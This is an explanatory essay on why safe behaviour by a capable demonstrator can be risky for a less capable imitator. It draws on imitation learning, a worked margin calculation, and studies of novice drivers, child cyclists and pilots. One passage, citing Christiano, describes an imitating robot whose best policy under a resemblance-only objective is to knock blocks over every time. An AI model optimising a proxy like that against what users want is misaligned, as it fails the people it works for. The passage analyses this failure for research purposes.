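# Why safe behavior for a capable demonstrator can be dangerous for a less capable learner

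## When a demonstrator's risk level is too high for the learner

People and machines often learn a task by copying someone who already does it well. A new driver watches a parent, a robot follows recordings of a human operator, and a small language model trains on text that a larger one wrote. Copying spares the learner most of the trial and error, which is much of its appeal in tasks where errors injure people. But an expert can work close to the point of failure because they rarely slip, or because they know something about the situation that makes it safe. A learner that copies the visible behavior without that skill or knowledge takes a larger risk than the expert did, even if the expert did nothing wrong.

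### Terms

The demonstrator is the agent whose behavior another agent, the learner, copies. For AI models, these are usually called the teacher and the student. Each follows a policy, a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each situation.

Experts tend to leave a margin between what they do and the point where failure occurs, such as the distance between a car and the edge of the road. *EnsembleDAgger* (2018), a paper on safe robot learning, treats a novice's action as a disturbed version of the expert's, and hypothesizes that how large a disturbance a system can tolerate depends on how far it is from danger. The expert's margin is therefore also the learner's allowance for error, even though the expert chose it to allow for the expert's own errors.

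A behavior's risk level is how likely a particular agent is to fail when performing it and how bad the failure would be. For example, the risk level of driving 60 centimeters from the edge depends on who is driving.

One difference between the agents that can raise the risk level is a capability gap, where the learner cannot carry out the demonstrator's actions as reliably. *The role of feedback for sensorimotor decisions under risk* (Wolf, Belopolsky and Lappe, 2026) gives the example of a soccer penalty. A ball close to the post is hard for the goalkeeper to reach, and an experienced player can aim there because the ball mostly lands near the chosen spot. A less experienced player who aims at the same spot will often hit the post or miss the goal, and so does better to aim nearer the center.

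The other is an information gap, where the demonstrator acts on facts or observations that the learner lacks. A pedestrian looks both ways, sees that the road is clear and crosses against the red light. A second pedestrian, who has been looking at a phone, follows. The second pedestrian is able to cross a road but hasn't checked the traffic, and the gap between cars has shrunk by the time they step out. Pelé, Bellut and colleagues (2017), in *Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours*, describe how this can spread as an information cascade, in which people copy others even when their own information points the other way. The simplest case, in which only the demonstrator knows which of two doors is safe, comes up later with the methods for training under such a gap.

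Models of sequential decisions specify the probabilities of the next states for each state and action. A capability gap can be represented as a difference between the demonstrator's probabilities and the learner's. Price and Boutilier (2011), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation*, distinguish learners whose actions are identical to the demonstrator's from learners whose abilities differ. A learner with identical actions can treat what it sees happen to the demonstrator as data about what would happen to itself. If its abilities differ, the same observations can mislead it, so it needs a way to notice this and give them less weight.

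### How machines copy, and why copying looks safe

The most direct way to imitate a demonstrator is behavior cloning, which uses supervised learning to train a learner to predict the demonstrator's action a in each recorded situation x. Training adjusts the learner's policy π to maximize the sum of log π(a | x) over the recordings. That sum doesn't account for what happens after the learner acts. Distillation trains a student model on the outputs or probabilities of a teacher model. When the outputs are text, distillation amounts to behavior cloning in which each action is the choice of the next word or word fragment.

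According to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), imitation learning methods mainly aim to replicate the expert's behavior, and generally not to outperform the expert. The standard caution is about poor experts. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), for instance, warns that imitation may disappoint if the expert's behavior is suboptimal or inconsistent. That caution does not cover the problem here, where the demonstrator may be behaving well by its own standards.

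Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, explains the appeal of copying in *Against mimicry*, an essay for the explanatory website Arbital. A system that predicts what its user would do, and then does it, "never does anything you wouldn't do," which seems to rule out most catastrophes. Christiano objects that this guarantee lapses when the system and the user differ in ability. Suppose a human stacks some blocks in about 3 seconds, succeeding in 95% of trials and knocking the pile over in the rest. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack them, but it can knock the pile over much as the human does. The user wants the robot to stack the blocks, even slowly, but the demonstrations contain no slow successes. They do contain collapses, so if training rewards only resemblance to the human, the robot's best available policy is to knock the pile over every time.

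Guarantees exist for imitators without such a gap. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen and Hutter, 2021) proves that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, there is an upper bound on its probability when the paper's imitator acts instead. The imitator deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator for more data. These requests quickly become rare. However, the proof treats both parties as policies that pick actions given past interactions, and it assumes the environment responds to an action in the same way whoever picked it. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an imitator with less steady control or a worse view. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that the published arguments for extinction risk from advanced imitators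 of humans are flawed. Even if that is correct, a learner can still drive off a road because it is clumsy.

### A worked example

The effect is easy to underestimate, so here is an original example with invented numbers. An agent drives along an edge and aims to stay a distance m from it. Its steering error is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s, and it fails when an error toward the edge exceeds m. The probability of failure on one pass is Q(m/s), where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. It therefore depends only on how many standard deviations fit into the margin.

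The demonstrator has s = 0.2 m and keeps a margin of 0.6 m, or three standard deviations, so it fails with probability 0.135%, about once in 740 passes. The learner has s = 0.4 m, so the same margin is only 1.5 standard deviations, and it fails with probability 6.7%, about once in 15 passes. Doubling s multiplies the failure rate by about 50 because the tail of a normal distribution thins out so fast.

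To find out what the learner ought to do instead, we need prices. Margin usually costs something, such as time, a longer path, or room on the other side. Let it cost c per meter, and let a failure cost L. The expected cost of a pass is

C(m) = c m + L Q(m/s).

One more sliver of margin adds c per meter to the first term and takes (L/s) φ(m/s) per meter off the second, where φ(z) = exp(−z²/2) / √(2π) is the height of the normal curve. The cost is lowest where the two rates are equal:

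exp(−m² / (2s²)) = c s √(2π) / L.

Taking logarithms and solving for m gives the best margin:

m = s √( 2 ln( L / (c s √(2π)) ) ).

The formula has a solution only if L is larger than c s √(2π). Below that, the loss from failure is too small to justify any margin. Let c = 1 and L = 45.1. This value of L makes 0.6 m the best margin for the demonstrator, so the result does not depend on the demonstrator being reckless.

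| Who drives, and how | Margin | Failure probability | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator at its best margin | 0.60 m | 0.135% | 0.66 |
| Learner, copying the demonstrator's margin | 0.60 m | 6.7% | 3.61 |
| Learner, matching the demonstrator's failure probability | 1.20 m | 0.135% | 1.26 |
| Learner at its own best margin | 1.10 m | 0.29% | 1.23 |

A learner that copies the demonstrator's margin incurs nearly three times the loss it would under its own best policy. That policy stays almost twice as far from the edge as the demonstrator does and still fails about twice as often. Each extra standard deviation of safety requires 0.2 m of margin for the demonstrator and 0.4 m for the learner, so the learner should stay slightly fewer standard deviations from the edge. Matching the demonstrator's failure probability instead raises the loss only 2% above the optimum, so a trainer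 who cannot estimate c and L would lose little here by holding the failure rate fixed and letting the margin grow.

Setting the margin too small is also worse than setting it too large. Staying half a meter too close to the edge raises the learner's expected loss by about 2.4, while staying half a meter too far away raises it by less than 0.4. A trainer who is unsure of the learner's error should therefore use a high estimate. The margin can shrink as the learner improves. At s = 0.3 m, the best margin is 0.86 m.

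A learner can also be at greater risk because it has less information than the demonstrator. Suppose it steers as steadily as the demonstrator but has to guess where the edge is, with an independent normal error of about 0.35 m. Its steering and guessing errors combine to a standard deviation of about 0.4 m, so if it aims to stay 0.6 m from where it believes the edge is, it fails about as often as the clumsy learner. A better view would help this learner, but practice at steering would not.

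The calculation depends most on the assumption that errors follow a normal distribution. Real errors include lapses of attention and other large mistakes that would be almost impossible under that distribution, so very small failure probabilities calculated this way are probably too low. The model has a good record for ordinary aiming movements. *Competition Rather Than Observation and Cooperation Facilitates Optimal Motor Planning* (Tanae, Ota and Takiyama, 2021) uses a model of the same form, averaging the score over a normal spread of endpoints to find each person's best point of aim.

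Learners left to choose their own safety margin may choose one that is too small for their skill. Dekker and Nardini (2015), in *Risky visuomotor choices during rapid reaching in childhood*, had 48 children aged 6 to 11 and 15 adults touch a target circle on a screen under time pressure while avoiding an overlapping penalty circle. They used the scatter of each person's touches to compute the aim point that would have earned that person the most. Adults aimed very close to this point, but children of all ages aimed too near the penalty. In the hardest condition, the youngest earned as little as 40% of what they could have expected, while adults averaged more than 90%. The children estimated how often they would hit a circle about as accurately as the adults did, so they knew roughly how unsteady they were but still did not aim far enough from the penalty.

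Adults can also adjust too little when their apparent precision changes. Wolf and colleagues had 120 students make quick eye movements to a bar, where landing on one half earned points and landing on the other lost them. In the second half of the experiment, they added random error to the feedback to make the students seem less precise. The best aim point moved away from the penalty by 0.24 to 0.28 degrees of visual angle, but the students moved their aim by only 0.09 degrees. Part of this shortfall may be due to the instructions, which said that a different algorithm was now computing where the students had looked, so some students may reasonably have blamed the algorithm for the added error.

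### When copying does no harm

A ratio of fifty does not by itself show that copying is harmful. At the shared margin of 0.6 m, the learner's extra failures add an average loss of about 6.5% of L per pass. With L at 45.1, that comes to 2.95, far more than anything else in the example contributes. If failure means clipping a plastic cone in an empty parking lot, and L is 0.5, it comes to 0.03. The learner can set the cone up again, and it has learned something about its own steering. When failure does little harm or can be undone, copying a demonstrator's margin is a good way to begin.

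Whether a failure can be reversed matters more as the number of passes grows. If passes are independent, a learner that copies the demonstrator reaches an even chance of at least one failure within 10 passes. Reaching the same chance would take the learner about 240 passes at its own best margin, and the demonstrator about 510. If one failure ends the series, L has to include the value of everything that would have come after it.

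Copying is also harmless when the margin is ample for both agents. If both keep 2 m from the edge, the learner fails about once in 3.5 million passes. The demonstrator's failure probability is tens of quadrillions of times smaller, a difference that doesn't matter in practice. The learner keeps more distance than it needs, giving it a cost of 2.00 when 1.23 is possible, but it is safe. So the main quantity to check is the learner's own failure probability multiplied by the cost of failure, rather than how that probability compares with the demonstrator's.

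Finally, some actions need no skill or hidden knowledge. Fastening a seat belt protects a novice about as well as it protects a racing driver. In Price and Boutilier's terms, the two agents have identical actions here, and what happened to one is a fair guide to what will happen to the other. However, an easy action can lead to a situation that requires skill. Anyone can turn into a side road, but doing so may commit the driver to a stretch that only an expert can manage, as on the narrow cliff road in Ross and Bagnell (2014), *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*.

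### When the learner should not attempt the task

Sometimes the learner should not attempt the task, even at the best margin. Suppose a completed pass is worth V before costs and declining costs nothing. The learner should decline whenever its lowest achievable expected cost is greater than V.

In the worked example, neither the demonstrator nor the learner gains by driving if a pass is worth less than 0.66. Between 0.66 and 1.23, the demonstrator should drive but the learner should stay at home, whatever margin it might choose. A demonstration is most misleading in this range, because the learner concludes that the task is worth doing, which is true only for the demonstrator. Between 1.23 and 3.61, the learner gains by driving with its own margin, but would do better to stay at home than to copy the demonstrator's. Above 3.61, copying is better than staying at home, but the learner still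 gains 2.38 less per pass than it would with its own margin.

Physical limits can also make a pass not worth attempting. If the road leaves room for a margin of only 0.8 m, the learner fails 2.3% of the time and its lowest cost rises from 1.23 on the wide road to 1.83. A pass worth 1.5 is therefore no longer worthwhile. Not passing may also have a cost, as when somebody needs to reach a hospital, and that cost should be added to the value of passing.

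### What evidence of harm must show

The arithmetic shows that copying can hurt a weaker learner. To show convincingly that it does in a given case, a study has to establish that learners copy the behavior, that copying exposes them to more danger, and that the same exposure harms them more than it harms the demonstrator.

Machines trained by behavior cloning or distillation are trained directly to copy, so their copying is seldom in doubt, but copying by people has to be shown. Chaurand and Dang (2023), in *Social Influence in Pedestrians' Road Crossing Behavior*, placed some participants in a street simulator beside a supposed fellow participant who had the opposite attitude to risk, and people moved toward their companion's frequency of crossing. In an aiming task run by Tanae and colleagues, people who competed against a cautious opponent significantly changed where they aimed, but people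 who only watched a cautious partner did not. Each group had six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of watching. The result is weak evidence that people do not copy, but it is still a good reason not to assume that they do.

Judging whether a demonstrator increases a learner's exposure to risk requires knowing what the learner would have done alone. In Chaurand and Dang's simulator, the companion always had the opposite tendency to the participant, so habitual risk-takers moved toward their companion's more cautious behavior, which presumably reduced their exposure. It is harder to establish what people would have done alone by observing real streets. Pelé and colleagues filmed pedestrian crossings and found that 41.9% of pedestrians in Strasbourg and 2.1% in Nagoya crossed against the light. An Australian estimate they cite puts the collision risk of doing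 so at eight times that of crossing on green. The behavior and presence of others strongly influenced the decision to cross. But two people who step out one after the other may both have seen the same gap in the traffic, and researchers cannot always determine from film alone whether the second person checked the traffic or followed the first.

Equal exposure to a hazard is more dangerous for a less capable learner, as a cycling experiment shows. In *Children's Perception of Gap Affordances* (Plumert, Kearney and Cremer, 2004), 60 people on a stationary bicycle each crossed six intersections with projected traffic. Ten-year-olds, 12-year-olds and adults accepted almost identical gaps between cars, averaging 3.5, 3.5 and 3.6 seconds. But when they cleared the path of the oncoming car, the adults had 1.98 seconds to spare, the 12-year-olds 1.49 and the 10-year-olds 1.13. Simulated cars "hit"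 riders nine times in 360 crossings, and eight of those hits were in the 120 crossings by 10-year-olds. The children were a little slower to start and to reach the road. Neither delay was statistically significant alone, but together they used up much of the margin.

Later work supports this finding. In *Developmental differences across the lifespan in the use of perceptual information*, 12- and 14-year-olds in a two-lane version of the task had less time to spare than adults when the gaps in both lanes lined up. Plumert and Kearney conclude in their 2014 review, *How Do Children Perceive and Act on Dynamic Affordances*, that children take more risk than adults because they do not adjust their choice of gap to their less precise timing. However, the children in the 2004 experiment chose their gaps with no adult on the road to copy, so the result measures how much more dangerous an adult's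 choice is for a less able cyclist, but does not explain how the children came to make it.

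## Evidence from novice drivers

Plumert and colleagues tested cyclists with projected cars, whereas research on new drivers covers crashes on real roads. Most of its findings have more than one possible cause, because new drivers differ from experienced ones in age, temperament and habits as well as skill.

### The same distraction at the wheel

The closest driving counterpart to the cycling experiment looked at phone use and eating instead of gaps in traffic. *Distracted Driving and Risk of Road Crashes Among Novice and Experienced Drivers* (Klauer, Guo and colleagues, 2014) combined two studies that fitted private cars with cameras, accelerometers and other sensors. One followed 42 newly licensed drivers, aged 16 or just 17, for 18 months, and the other followed 109 adults for a year. The adults had driven for 20 years on average, according to *Drivers engaged in other tasks about 10 percent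 of the time*, a news release from the US National Institutes of Health.

The researchers identified 167 crashes and near-crashes among the novices and 518 among the adults. They coded what each driver was doing from five seconds before the event to one second after it began, and compared this with a random sample of uneventful driving to calculate an odds ratio for each task. A ratio of 2 means the odds of a crash or near-crash were twice as high during the task as without it. In the table, figures with two decimal places come from the published paper and figures with one come from Klauer's slides on the study. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

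| Task | Novices | Experienced drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Dialing a phone | 8.32 (2.83 to 24.42) | 2.49 (1.38 to 4.54) |
| Reaching for a phone | 7.05 (2.64 to 18.83) | 1.4 (0.3 to 6.1) |
| Reaching for another object | 8.00 (3.67 to 17.50) | 1.2 (0.6 to 2.3) |
| Looking at a roadside object | 3.90 (1.72 to 8.81) | 0.7 (0.4 to 1.2) |
| Texting | 3.87 (1.62 to 9.25) | not assessed |
| Eating | 2.99 (1.30 to 6.91) | 1.3 (0.7 to 2.1) |
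| Talking on a phone | 0.8 (0.4 to 1.5) | 0.7 (0.5 to 1.1) |

Dialing significantly raised the risk for both groups. Reaching, eating and looking at things by the roadside did so only for novices. Talking did so for neither group, which suggests that the danger comes from looking away from the road. The data in the slides support this. The odds of a crash or near-crash were 3.8 times as high when a driver's longest glance away lasted more than two seconds, and 8.9 times as high when it lasted more than five seconds.

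The intervals for the dialing figures overlap, although the figures themselves look far apart. A rough calculation from those intervals puts the novices' ratio at 3.3 times the experienced drivers', with a 95% interval from just under 1 to about 11, so chance could just about explain the difference. The evidence is stronger for reaching for an object other than a phone, where the novices' ratio is nearly seven times the experienced drivers', with an interval from about 2.4 to 19. The result for looking at a roadside object is similar.

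Each odds ratio compares a group with its own baseline, and novices have a much higher baseline risk. Klauer told Insurance Journal (2014) that novices in earlier studies had crashes and near-crashes at nearly four times the rate of experienced drivers. If the baselines differ by a factor of four, a novice who is dialing has about 13 times the risk of an experienced driver who is dialing, and a minute of dialing adds about 20 times as much risk for the novice. The odds ratios alone therefore understate how much more dangerous the same act is for a novice.

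The novices were all teenagers, so the comparison cannot separate inexperience from youth. Young (2015), in *Revised Odds Ratio Estimates of Secondary Tasks*, reanalyzed the data on the experienced drivers and argued that aggressive, reckless and impaired driving had probably inflated the ratios. Young estimated that crashes and near-crashes would rise by 24% to 34% if drivers gave up all secondary tasks. The same confounding could affect the novices, since a teenager who reaches for a bag at speed may be careless in other ways. Klauer and colleagues used a statistical model that allowed each driver a separate baseline, which reduces the problem but does not account for drivers who are reckless only on certain trips.

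### Whether new drivers copy

A parent may dial a phone while driving and not crash, but doing the same would be much more dangerous for a teenager. It is hard to establish whether teenagers do copy their parents' driving, because they also share genes, neighborhoods and often a car with them.

Parents and children report similar driving. In *The "genetics" of driving behavior*, Bianchi and Summala (2004) had 174 parent-child pairs fill in questionnaires independently. The parents' driving style predicted their children's even after controlling for lifestyle and how much each of them drove. Bianchi and Summala suppose that children could inherit their habits as well as learn them by example, and questionnaires cannot separate the two influences.

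The resemblance looks weaker when driving is measured with instruments. When accelerometers recorded 42 parents and their newly licensed teenagers for 18 months, the correlation between a parent's risky maneuvers and the teenager's was only 0.18. It fell to 0.09 after an adjustment for shared personality, although the sample was too small to show that this drop was real. Even a correlation of 0.18 means that parents' risky driving accounts for only about 3% of the variation in their teenagers' risky driving.

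A different set of family recordings, made over nine months, is more suggestive. New drivers drove most like their relatives at the start and gradually developed their own style. Genetic influence would not fade in nine months, so something learned from the family, or something about the early trips, must explain the initial likeness. The likeness was stronger for braking and accelerating than for speeding.

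Parents influence their children's driving in other ways. *Parents' and peers' contribution to risky driving of male teen drivers* (2015) used recorders in 121 Israeli families. Sons had more risky events if their parents did, but also if their parents were anxious, aggressive or keen on thrills, or if their friends approved of risky driving. The families were in a randomized trial, and sons whose parents received feedback or training drove more safely than the control group. *In-Vehicle Feedback With or Without Parent Communication Training and Teenage Driving Behaviors* (2026) reports a trial of teenagers with traffic violations, in which feedback from a device in the car reduced risky events only when the parents also learned how to talk about it. Neither trial isolated the effect of the parents' own driving, so these results show that parents influence teenagers' driving, but not that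 teenagers copy them.

Experiments with passengers avoid the problem of shared temperament because researchers assign the passengers. In one simulator study, 66 young men drove alone and then with a supposed peer who either accepted or disliked risk. The risk-accepting passenger made them more likely to run red lights than the cautious one did (odds ratio 1.84, 1.19 to 2.86). *The Effect of Teenage Passengers on Simulated Risky Driving Among Teenagers* describes similar trials with both sexes, whose results were generally in the same direction. But the passengers didn't demonstrate any driving, so the young men were responding to what someone seemed to approve of and had no expert's margin to copy.

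Other traffic does provide a demonstration. In a further simulator experiment, drivers took more risks at traffic lights when the surrounding cars ran yellow lights than when the road was empty. The presence of other cars may itself make people hurry, so a comparison with law-abiding traffic would have been more informative. Outside the simulator, Connolly and Åberg, in *Some contagion models of speeding*, proposed that drivers compare their speed with that of nearby cars, so speeding can lead to more speeding, and gave some preliminary supporting data.

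In *Attitudes Toward Speeding*, Steinbach, McDonough and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 16,000 US drivers, and 49% agreed that driving with the flow of traffic is safer for them than obeying the speed limit. They may be partly right, because a car that moves much more slowly than the rest forces other drivers to brake or overtake. A new driver's best speed therefore depends partly on everyone else's. But the flow also reflects the judgment of people who can read the road better than the new driver can.

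For *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?* (2018), Day, Thompson and colleagues interviewed 13 newly qualified drivers in the north of England about once a month. At first most of them kept larger safety margins than other drivers, which simple copying would not predict. One said that, for fear of stalling at junctions, "I will just sit there for massive gaps." By the third month, all of them drove faster, followed other cars more closely and accepted smaller gaps. They mostly put this down to better skills and more confidence, although one mentioned friends who thought it was time to drive a bit faster.

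So new drivers' margins do become more like those of experienced drivers, but largely for their own reasons, if their accounts are accurate. Phone use may change in a similar way. Klauer and colleagues found that novices engaged in high-risk secondary tasks more often over the months, while the adults' rate stayed steady. The adults came from a separate study, so the data cannot show whom the novices were imitating, if anyone.

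### Skid training and confidence

Some courses try to teach learners an expert's emergency skills, but learners may come away believing they have skills they lack. In a 1996 experiment in Stockholm, 53 learner drivers spent half an hour in a car with equipment that simulated a slippery road. Instructors trained a random half of them, the "skill" group, to brake and swerve as well as possible. They taught the rest, the "insight" group, that a driver's ability to brake and swerve in an emergency may be limited and unpredictable. When the learners returned a week later, those in the skill group rated their own ability higher than those in the insight group rated theirs, but performed no better.

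In the worked example of the driver near an edge, suppose the clumsy learner has a steering error of 0.4 m but believes it is only 0.3 m. It would then choose a margin of 0.86 m instead of 1.10 m, and would fail about five times as often as it should.

Whether real drivers behave this way is less clear. Finland made skid training compulsory in 1990, and researchers mailed questionnaires to 41,000 people who had received their licenses just before or just after the change. About three quarters replied. The training had no effect on crashes in slippery conditions, for men or for women. In a smaller survey, drivers who had taken the course were more confident and less afraid of slippery roads. If the course had made drivers more confident but no more skilled, and the confidence had led them to take more risks, crashes should have increased. Either the training taught something useful that offset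 the extra risk, or the drivers felt more confident but drove no differently.

Reviewers have nevertheless tended to blame overconfidence. *How useful is additional training after driving licence acquisition?*, a fact sheet from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, says that compulsory skid courses in Norway, Sweden and Finland either did not change crash risk or increased it, because drivers thought they had mastered skills that a short course cannot teach. *How can we produce safer new drivers?* (Helman, Grayson and Parkes, 2010) lists evaluations from Norway, Oregon and Finland as examples of training that made some measure of safety worse. In Finland, training raised drivers' confidence but did not increase crashes, so it is an example only if confidence counts as a measure of safety.

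The most careful American study found no sign that skid training made young drivers overconfident. Farmer and Wells (2015), in *Crash and Citation Records of Young Drivers with Skid Avoidance Training*, offered a free 90-minute skid course to a random half of 2,976 graduates of a Maryland driving school. The group offered the course then had 8.7 police-reported crashes per 100,000 days, and the other group had 8.6. In a later survey, drivers who had taken the course rated their overall confidence at an average of 5.72 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.76 for those who had not been offered it.

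These results conflict less than they seem to. Instructors in Maryland put more emphasis on slowing down to avoid a skid than on recovering from one, so their course was closer to Stockholm's insight lesson than to its skill lesson. Farmer and Wells also surveyed the students more than two years after they had finished basic driver education, when a rise in confidence like the one in Stockholm could have faded. Only about a third of those they contacted gave usable answers.

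The Maryland figures can't rule out a benefit either. Only 16% of the students accepted the offer, so even a course that cut its graduates' crashes by 30% would have lowered the whole group's rate by about 5%, far too little for a study of this size to detect. Montana's skid-car program also had no clear benefit. In Western Transportation Institute's *Effects of Defensive Vehicle Handling Training* (2016), trained and untrained drivers did not differ significantly in collisions or near misses after the researchers adjusted for how much they drove.

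### What makes novices crash

New drivers improve quickly. Helman and colleagues describe a survey of 911 American high school students who reported 3.2 collisions per 10,000 miles in their first 250 miles of driving on their own. The rate fell to 1.8 by 500 miles and about 0.7 by 1,000. Sagberg (1997) surveyed about 23,000 drivers aged 18 to 20 in Norway for *Accident risk among novice drivers* and found that their risk halved in the first nine or ten months.

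This pace makes it hard to blame the whole problem on youth, since a teenager hardly matures in the time it takes to drive 1,000 miles. Older beginners also improve. Among 40,661 new drivers in Nova Scotia, the collision rate fell by 33% between the first and sixth months, and by 27% among those aged 20 or older. Age also has its own effect, with the youngest beginners at the greatest risk, but Helman and colleagues conclude that experience matters more.

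A more serious alternative explanation is that novice drivers crash because they take risks, not because they lack skill. *Explaining the Association between Driver's Age and the Risk of Causing a Road Crash* analyzed records of about 118,000 drivers. Drivers aged 18 to 24 made up 16.0% of the cases and 9.6% of the controls. The paper attributed most of the excess risk of the youngest and oldest drivers to risky behavior or loss of capabilities, and much less to their vehicles or driving conditions. Helman and colleagues also cite a 1974 finding that licensed race drivers had worse safety records on ordinary roads than other people did, which suggests that excellent control of a car does not make someone a safe driver.

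But an appetite for risk cannot easily explain the early drop in new drivers' collision risk. British drivers surveyed over their first three years reported more speeding and other violations as time went on, while their collision risk fell. Day and colleagues' interviewees also drove faster during the months when new drivers' risk usually drops. Day and colleagues suggest, however, that new drivers may learn to slow down in the few places where speed is most dangerous, such as bends, even as their general speed rises. If so, part of the improvement in "skill" would be a better choice of when to take risks. Risk-taking is also hard to distinguish from misjudgment, since a driver who enters a bend too fast may be looking for a thrill or may have misread the bend.

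Novices probably lack judgment and attention rather than steering ability. Simons-Morton and Ehsani (2016), in *Learning to Drive Safely*, report that most people learn to handle a car reasonably well in about six hours. Judgment and attention take much longer. They compare the novice to someone learning to juggle, who needs full concentration for three objects, while an expert can juggle more and eat an apple at the same time. Similarly, an experienced driver can be deep in conversation and still react at once to brake lights ahead. This difference in spare attention would explain the results for reaching and eating.

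Novices may also fail to notice danger. Two drivers with the same view of the road still have an information gap if only one of them sees that a car is about to pull out. Helman and colleagues describe an experiment that measured how much people sweated while watching videos of developing hazards. New drivers with more than 1,000 miles of experience began to respond much like people who had been driving for at least three years. Britain added a hazard-perception test to its theory exam in 2002, and Helman and colleagues attribute substantial reductions in some types of collision to the training that accompanied the test.

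Eye movements provide weaker support. A meta-analysis described in *The Role of Eye Tracking Technology in Assessing Older Driver Safety* found that inexperienced drivers scan less widely from side to side, but found no difference in their fixations or vertical search. Day and colleagues also mention a small study in which hazard perception hardly changed between the first and ninth months after licensing, which weakens the case that better hazard perception causes the early fall in crashes.

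Darkness makes some of these problems worse. Collisions at night are more common among younger drivers, and a few of Day and colleagues' interviewees struggled to judge their car's width on unlit roads. Novices may therefore crash more partly because of when they drive, not only because they lack skill, but their lack of skill is also more dangerous at night.

### Graduated licensing

Graduated licensing is mainly meant to keep novices out of conditions too hard for them. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) describes three stages: supervised learning, an intermediate license that limits high-risk driving, and a full license. In the Maryland system that applied to Farmer and Wells's students, learners had to hold a permit for at least nine months and complete 60 hours of supervised practice, ten at night. After passing the test, drivers under 18 could not drive alone between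 midnight and 5 a.m. or carry teenage passengers for the first five months. They could get a full license after 18 months without a moving violation.

Graduated licensing systems work better than anything else governments have tried for new drivers. IIHS cites evaluations from the United States, Canada and Australia showing substantial reductions in crashes, and national US studies in which strong limits on night driving and teenage passengers reduced fatal crashes. Helman and colleagues find the largest benefits among the youngest drivers, but are less sure that the benefits last once the restrictions end. We would expect them to last if the system produced better drivers rather than temporarily keeping poor drivers out of dangerous situations. Simons-Morton and Ehsani add that nobody has worked out how much of the effect comes from later licensing, extra practice or the restrictions themselves.

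The case for extra practice has recently become a little stronger. Helman and colleagues wrote in 2010 that experience before the license did not seem to affect collisions after it, perhaps because driving with a supervisor is so unlike driving alone. But Virginia Tech's *New study* (2025), which used in-car cameras to follow 82 teenagers for 22 months, through the permit phase and their first year alone, reports that those with more supervised practice had 12 crashes or near-crashes per 1,000 hours of independent driving, against 17 for those with less. Practice on varied roads and at night was also associated with fewer crashes. However, the researchers did not assign the amount of practice, and parents who supervise more of it may differ from other parents in ways that also make their children safer.

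## Evidence from pilots

Researchers have an advantage in studying pilots rather than drivers because radar records both an aircraft's path and the storm in front of it. They can therefore check whether a crew flew through bad weather just after another crew had done so. The best records cover airline crews, who are all highly trained, so they can help to show whether pilots follow one another into danger, but not whether following is worse for a less skilled pilot. The records on less experienced pilots are much poorer.

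### Following another aircraft through a storm

Rhoda and Pawlak (1999), in *An Assessment of Thunderstorm Penetrations and Deviations by Commercial Aircraft*, studied about 4,300 flights arriving in the Dallas-Fort Worth area on nine thunderstorm days in 1997. They found 1,952 encounters between an aircraft and a storm cell in 63 hours of data. An analyst watched animations of the weather and flight tracks to identify the crews that turned aside. Crews flew through about two thirds of the cells.

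The comparison in heavy weather was between the crews of followers, which were aircraft on a route that another had flown in the previous ten minutes, and the crews of leaders, which were aircraft on a route that none had flown in that time. Weather counted as heavy at level 3 or above on a six-level scale of rain intensity. Level 3 is roughly where air traffic controllers expect pilots to start asking for a way around. The last row of the table is the first row minus the second.

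| Where the crew met heavy weather | Leaders that flew through | Followers that flew through |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 79 of 298 (26.5%) | 344 of 610 (56.4%) |
| Within 25 km of the airport | 22 of 51 (43.1%) | 211 of 220 (95.9%) |
| Farther out | 57 of 247 (23.1%) | 133 of 390 (34.1%) |

The lower two rows are less reliable than the first. Rhoda and Pawlak report 93% for followers near the airport, but their counts give 96%. Elsewhere they say that crews near the airport flew through 266 of 297 heavy storms, but the leaders and followers in the table add up to 233 of 271. These totals cannot both be right, because 26 extra encounters cannot include 33 extra penetrations. The overall counts agree wherever they appear.

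Part of the overall gap arises because followers met 36% of their heavy storms near the airport, compared with 17% for leaders, and most crews that close to landing carry on. If both groups had met the same share near the airport, the gap would have been about 23 percentage points instead of 30.

That is still a large gap, but it need not be due to copying. A crew that hears over the radio that the ride ahead was smooth has learned something useful about the route. The weather can also determine which crews count as followers. When a storm is bad enough to turn every crew away, nobody uses the route, so the next crew to arrive counts as a leader and will probably turn away too. When the route is passable, traffic keeps flowing, so there are crews to count as followers.

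Rhoda and Pawlak also found that crews running more than 15 minutes late flew through 51% of the heavy storms they met, compared with 15% for other crews. Busy periods may both delay crews and make them follow other aircraft closely. Rhoda and Pawlak tested the two factors separately and did not interview the pilots.

*Prediction of Terminal-area Weather Penetration based on Operational Factors* (Lin and Balakrishnan, 2013) considered many factors together, using data from eight storm days at Chicago O'Hare in 2008. Lin and Balakrishnan trained 500 decision trees to vote on whether a flight would pass through severe weather, then scored each variable by how much it improved the prediction. The extent of bad weather within 50 km of the airport scored highest, at 22.7. The number of aircraft on the same stream in the previous 30 minutes scored 10.6, and flights with more aircraft ahead were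 more likely to go through. Lin and Balakrishnan conclude that such operational factors matter less than the weather.

The number of aircraft on the same stream in the *next* 30 minutes had one of the lower scores, 6.7, but copying cannot explain that score because a crew cannot copy the aircraft behind it. Much of the predictive value of traffic may therefore come from how busy or how passable the route was. The scores measure usefulness for prediction, which is divided among related variables, so they don't show how much of the remaining value comes from copying.

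In a smaller study, *Observations of aircraft proximity to weather for use in rerouting decision aids*, Hyams (1999) examined 12 hours of data recorded as a cold front passed and found no sign that crews follow others into worse weather. Followers spent slightly less time in the weather than the aircraft ahead of them, but the difference was not significant. Hyams suggests that the weather may have been severe enough to reduce the leader's influence.

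Crews may also follow one another in turning away. Rhoda, Kocab and Pawlak found that nearly all crews close to the airport stay on course until one of them turns away. Their later paper, *Aircraft Encounters with Thunderstorms in Enroute vs. Terminal Airspace* (2002), compared aircraft cruising over Memphis with aircraft arriving there during the same storms. Cruising crews flew through moderate rain six times and through nothing heavier. Arriving crews appeared to fly through moderate or heavier rain 414 times. A crew loses little by turning away at cruising height, but near the runway it can lose its place in the landing queue.

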